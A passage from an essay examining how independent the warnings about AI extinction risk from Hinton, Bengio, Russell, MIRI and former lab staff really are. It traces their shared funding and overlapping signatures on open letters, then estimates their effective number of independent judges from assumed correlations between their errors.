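The other answer is that anyone who wanted money would work for a lab. Anthropic alone raised nearly 350 times as much in its November share sale as donors and governments have given or promised LawZero. This is a good reply to the suggestion that people like Bengio and Russell warn about AI to get rich. It doesn't address selection, because donors can fill a field with like-minded people without paying them especially well.

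The effect on each person depends on what they would lose if they stopped worrying. Hinton, who is retired and runs no institute, would lose only some invitations. Russell would keep his professorship but might find it awkward to explain his change of mind to the people who fund his center. MIRI would no longer have a purpose. Bengio's interest is more complicated, because LawZero's case for funding requires the danger to be both real and solvable. He told researchers in October that he had a plan to secure "billions more", and he is unlikely to raise that money by saying either that AI is safe or that nothing can be done.

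### The same people on different letters

Open letters make a small number of connected people look like a series of separate groups. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its list of signatories begins with Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, and also includes Russell.

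The list includes many of their colleagues. At least fifteen signers gave an affiliation with the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught. Norvig, Sutskever and Krueger signed, as did Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, who wrote the first off-switch paper with Russell.

Funding also connected some of the signers. Moskovitz and Tallinn signed, as did Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Center for AI Safety a few months earlier. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, signed as president of Anthropic. The organizers listed Hassabis and Dario Amodei with the professors under "AI Scientists", and some of the professors also worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Dividing the list into academics and company employees will therefore misclassify some people or count them twice.

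The signatures can still be sincere. The organizers said openly that they wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who took the risk seriously. But a list compiled to display agreement can't serve as a sample of opinion, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent could have signed it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, according to Fortune (2025). The other signatories were far more varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson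 and the actor Stephen Fry.

These people clearly don't belong to one San Francisco social circle, so the worry has spread well beyond it. Most of them can't check the technical argument themselves, though, and probably relied on scientists such as Hinton. They also may not all have feared extinction. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes a list of concerns in the text that begins with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with extinction.

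The containment letter of October 13, 2026, looks more independent in origin. More than 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models and to record every failure. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) reports that David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security. Security researchers have their own ways of judging whether a system is contained, and they were responding to break-ins that the companies had admitted. They recommended, for example, using computers with no internet connection to test models that can hack.

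But the letter was about hacking and containment, so it doesn't add 400 people to those who expect extinction. Its signers also overlap with the earlier lists. Nearly 70 were Canadian, including Hinton, Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had signed the 2023 statement as a professor in Toronto. Constantin covered the letter together with an interview Hinton gave The Guardian the same day. Hinton signed all three letters, so counting them and the interview as four pieces of evidence counts him four times.

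Skeptics have also signed open letters, including one that BCS, the British professional body for computing, published in July 2023. It had more than 1,300 signatures and called AI a force for good. Taylor (2023) quotes BCS's view that the technology won't end in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". The number of signatures on a letter depends on how many people the organizers reached and how mild the wording was, so neither side's total can replace a survey.

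The letters are more useful for showing what the heads of AI companies declined to sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares three of them. Musk was the only AI company leader who supported the pause letter of March 2023, which asked for restrictions. The leaders of all the major companies signed the extinction statement, which asked for no restrictions. None of them had signed the 2025 statement, which asked for a ban, by the end of the month it was published. Russell and Bengio signed all three, and Hinton signed the last two.

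One would expect this pattern if company leaders were happy to talk about extinction as long as they didn't have to give anything up. It also distinguishes them from Hinton, Bengio and Russell more clearly than the wording of their warnings does. Amodei went a little further in July 2026, when he and several other Anthropic founders joined staff from rival labs in calling for a new approach to regulating automated AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That could eventually slow Anthropic down, but it is far less restrictive than a ban.

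### How many independent opinions there are

The table lists the links that could make these people's errors similar. A blank funding entry means only that no donation has been found.

| Voice | Main sources of ideas | Money for safety work | Personal contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | His own work on neural networks; existing arguments about subgoals | No known funder | Bengio, LeCun, Sutskever; had met Bostrom by 2015 |
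| Bengio | Russell's book, Hinton's talk, his own research on reasoning | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Tallinn, Schmidt, Gates, Canada and Germany | Hinton, Russell, LeCun, Krueger |
| Russell | Turing, Wiener, Omohundro, Yudkowsky; his own work on off switches | Open Philanthropy | Norvig, Tegmark, Bengio; researchers close to MIRI |
| MIRI | Good's intelligence explosion; Yudkowsky's own arguments | Private donors and Open Philanthropy | Amodei, Hubinger and others who joined labs |
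| Resigned employees | Yudkowsky and LessWrong for some; coworkers and experience in the labs for others | Lab salaries; in some cases safety nonprofits afterward | One another's colleagues; Soares, in Coxon's case |

The effective number of judges gives a rough figure for this, supposing each of the five voices had estimated the risk (Russell hasn't). The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, or the average correlation over all pairs if some pairs are more closely correlated than others. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the values used for them are judgments.

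One reasonable set of guesses would be 0.7 for MIRI and the resigned employees, because so many safety staff came from the rationalist community, and 0.6 for Hinton and Bengio, who reacted to the same models. Russell might get 0.5 with Bengio, who read his book, and 0.5 with MIRI, which worked on the same problem. Hinton might get 0.3 with Russell and 0.3 with MIRI, since his main technical argument is his own. With 0.4 for the other four pairs, the average of all ten is 0.45, and the five voices are worth

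5 / (1 + 4 × 0.45) ≈ 1.8

independent judges. Someone who thinks that Bengio and Hinton really did work things out for themselves might choose an average of 0.25, which gives 2.5. Someone who thinks that nearly everything goes back to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few impressive chatbots might choose 0.65, which gives 1.4. Even at 0.25, then, five famous voices are worth only half their number. And because all five got onto the list by being worried, a larger effective number wouldn't correct for the absence of people like LeCun.

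With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, Hinton and Russell alone count as about 1.5 independent judges, compared with 1.8 for all five people. The other three add little because each has a close link to at least one other person in the group. Adding a sixth person whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with everyone else's would raise the total to about 2.3, but a sixth with a correlation of 0.7 would lower it to 1.6, because a simple average would then give even more weight to opinions it already contained.
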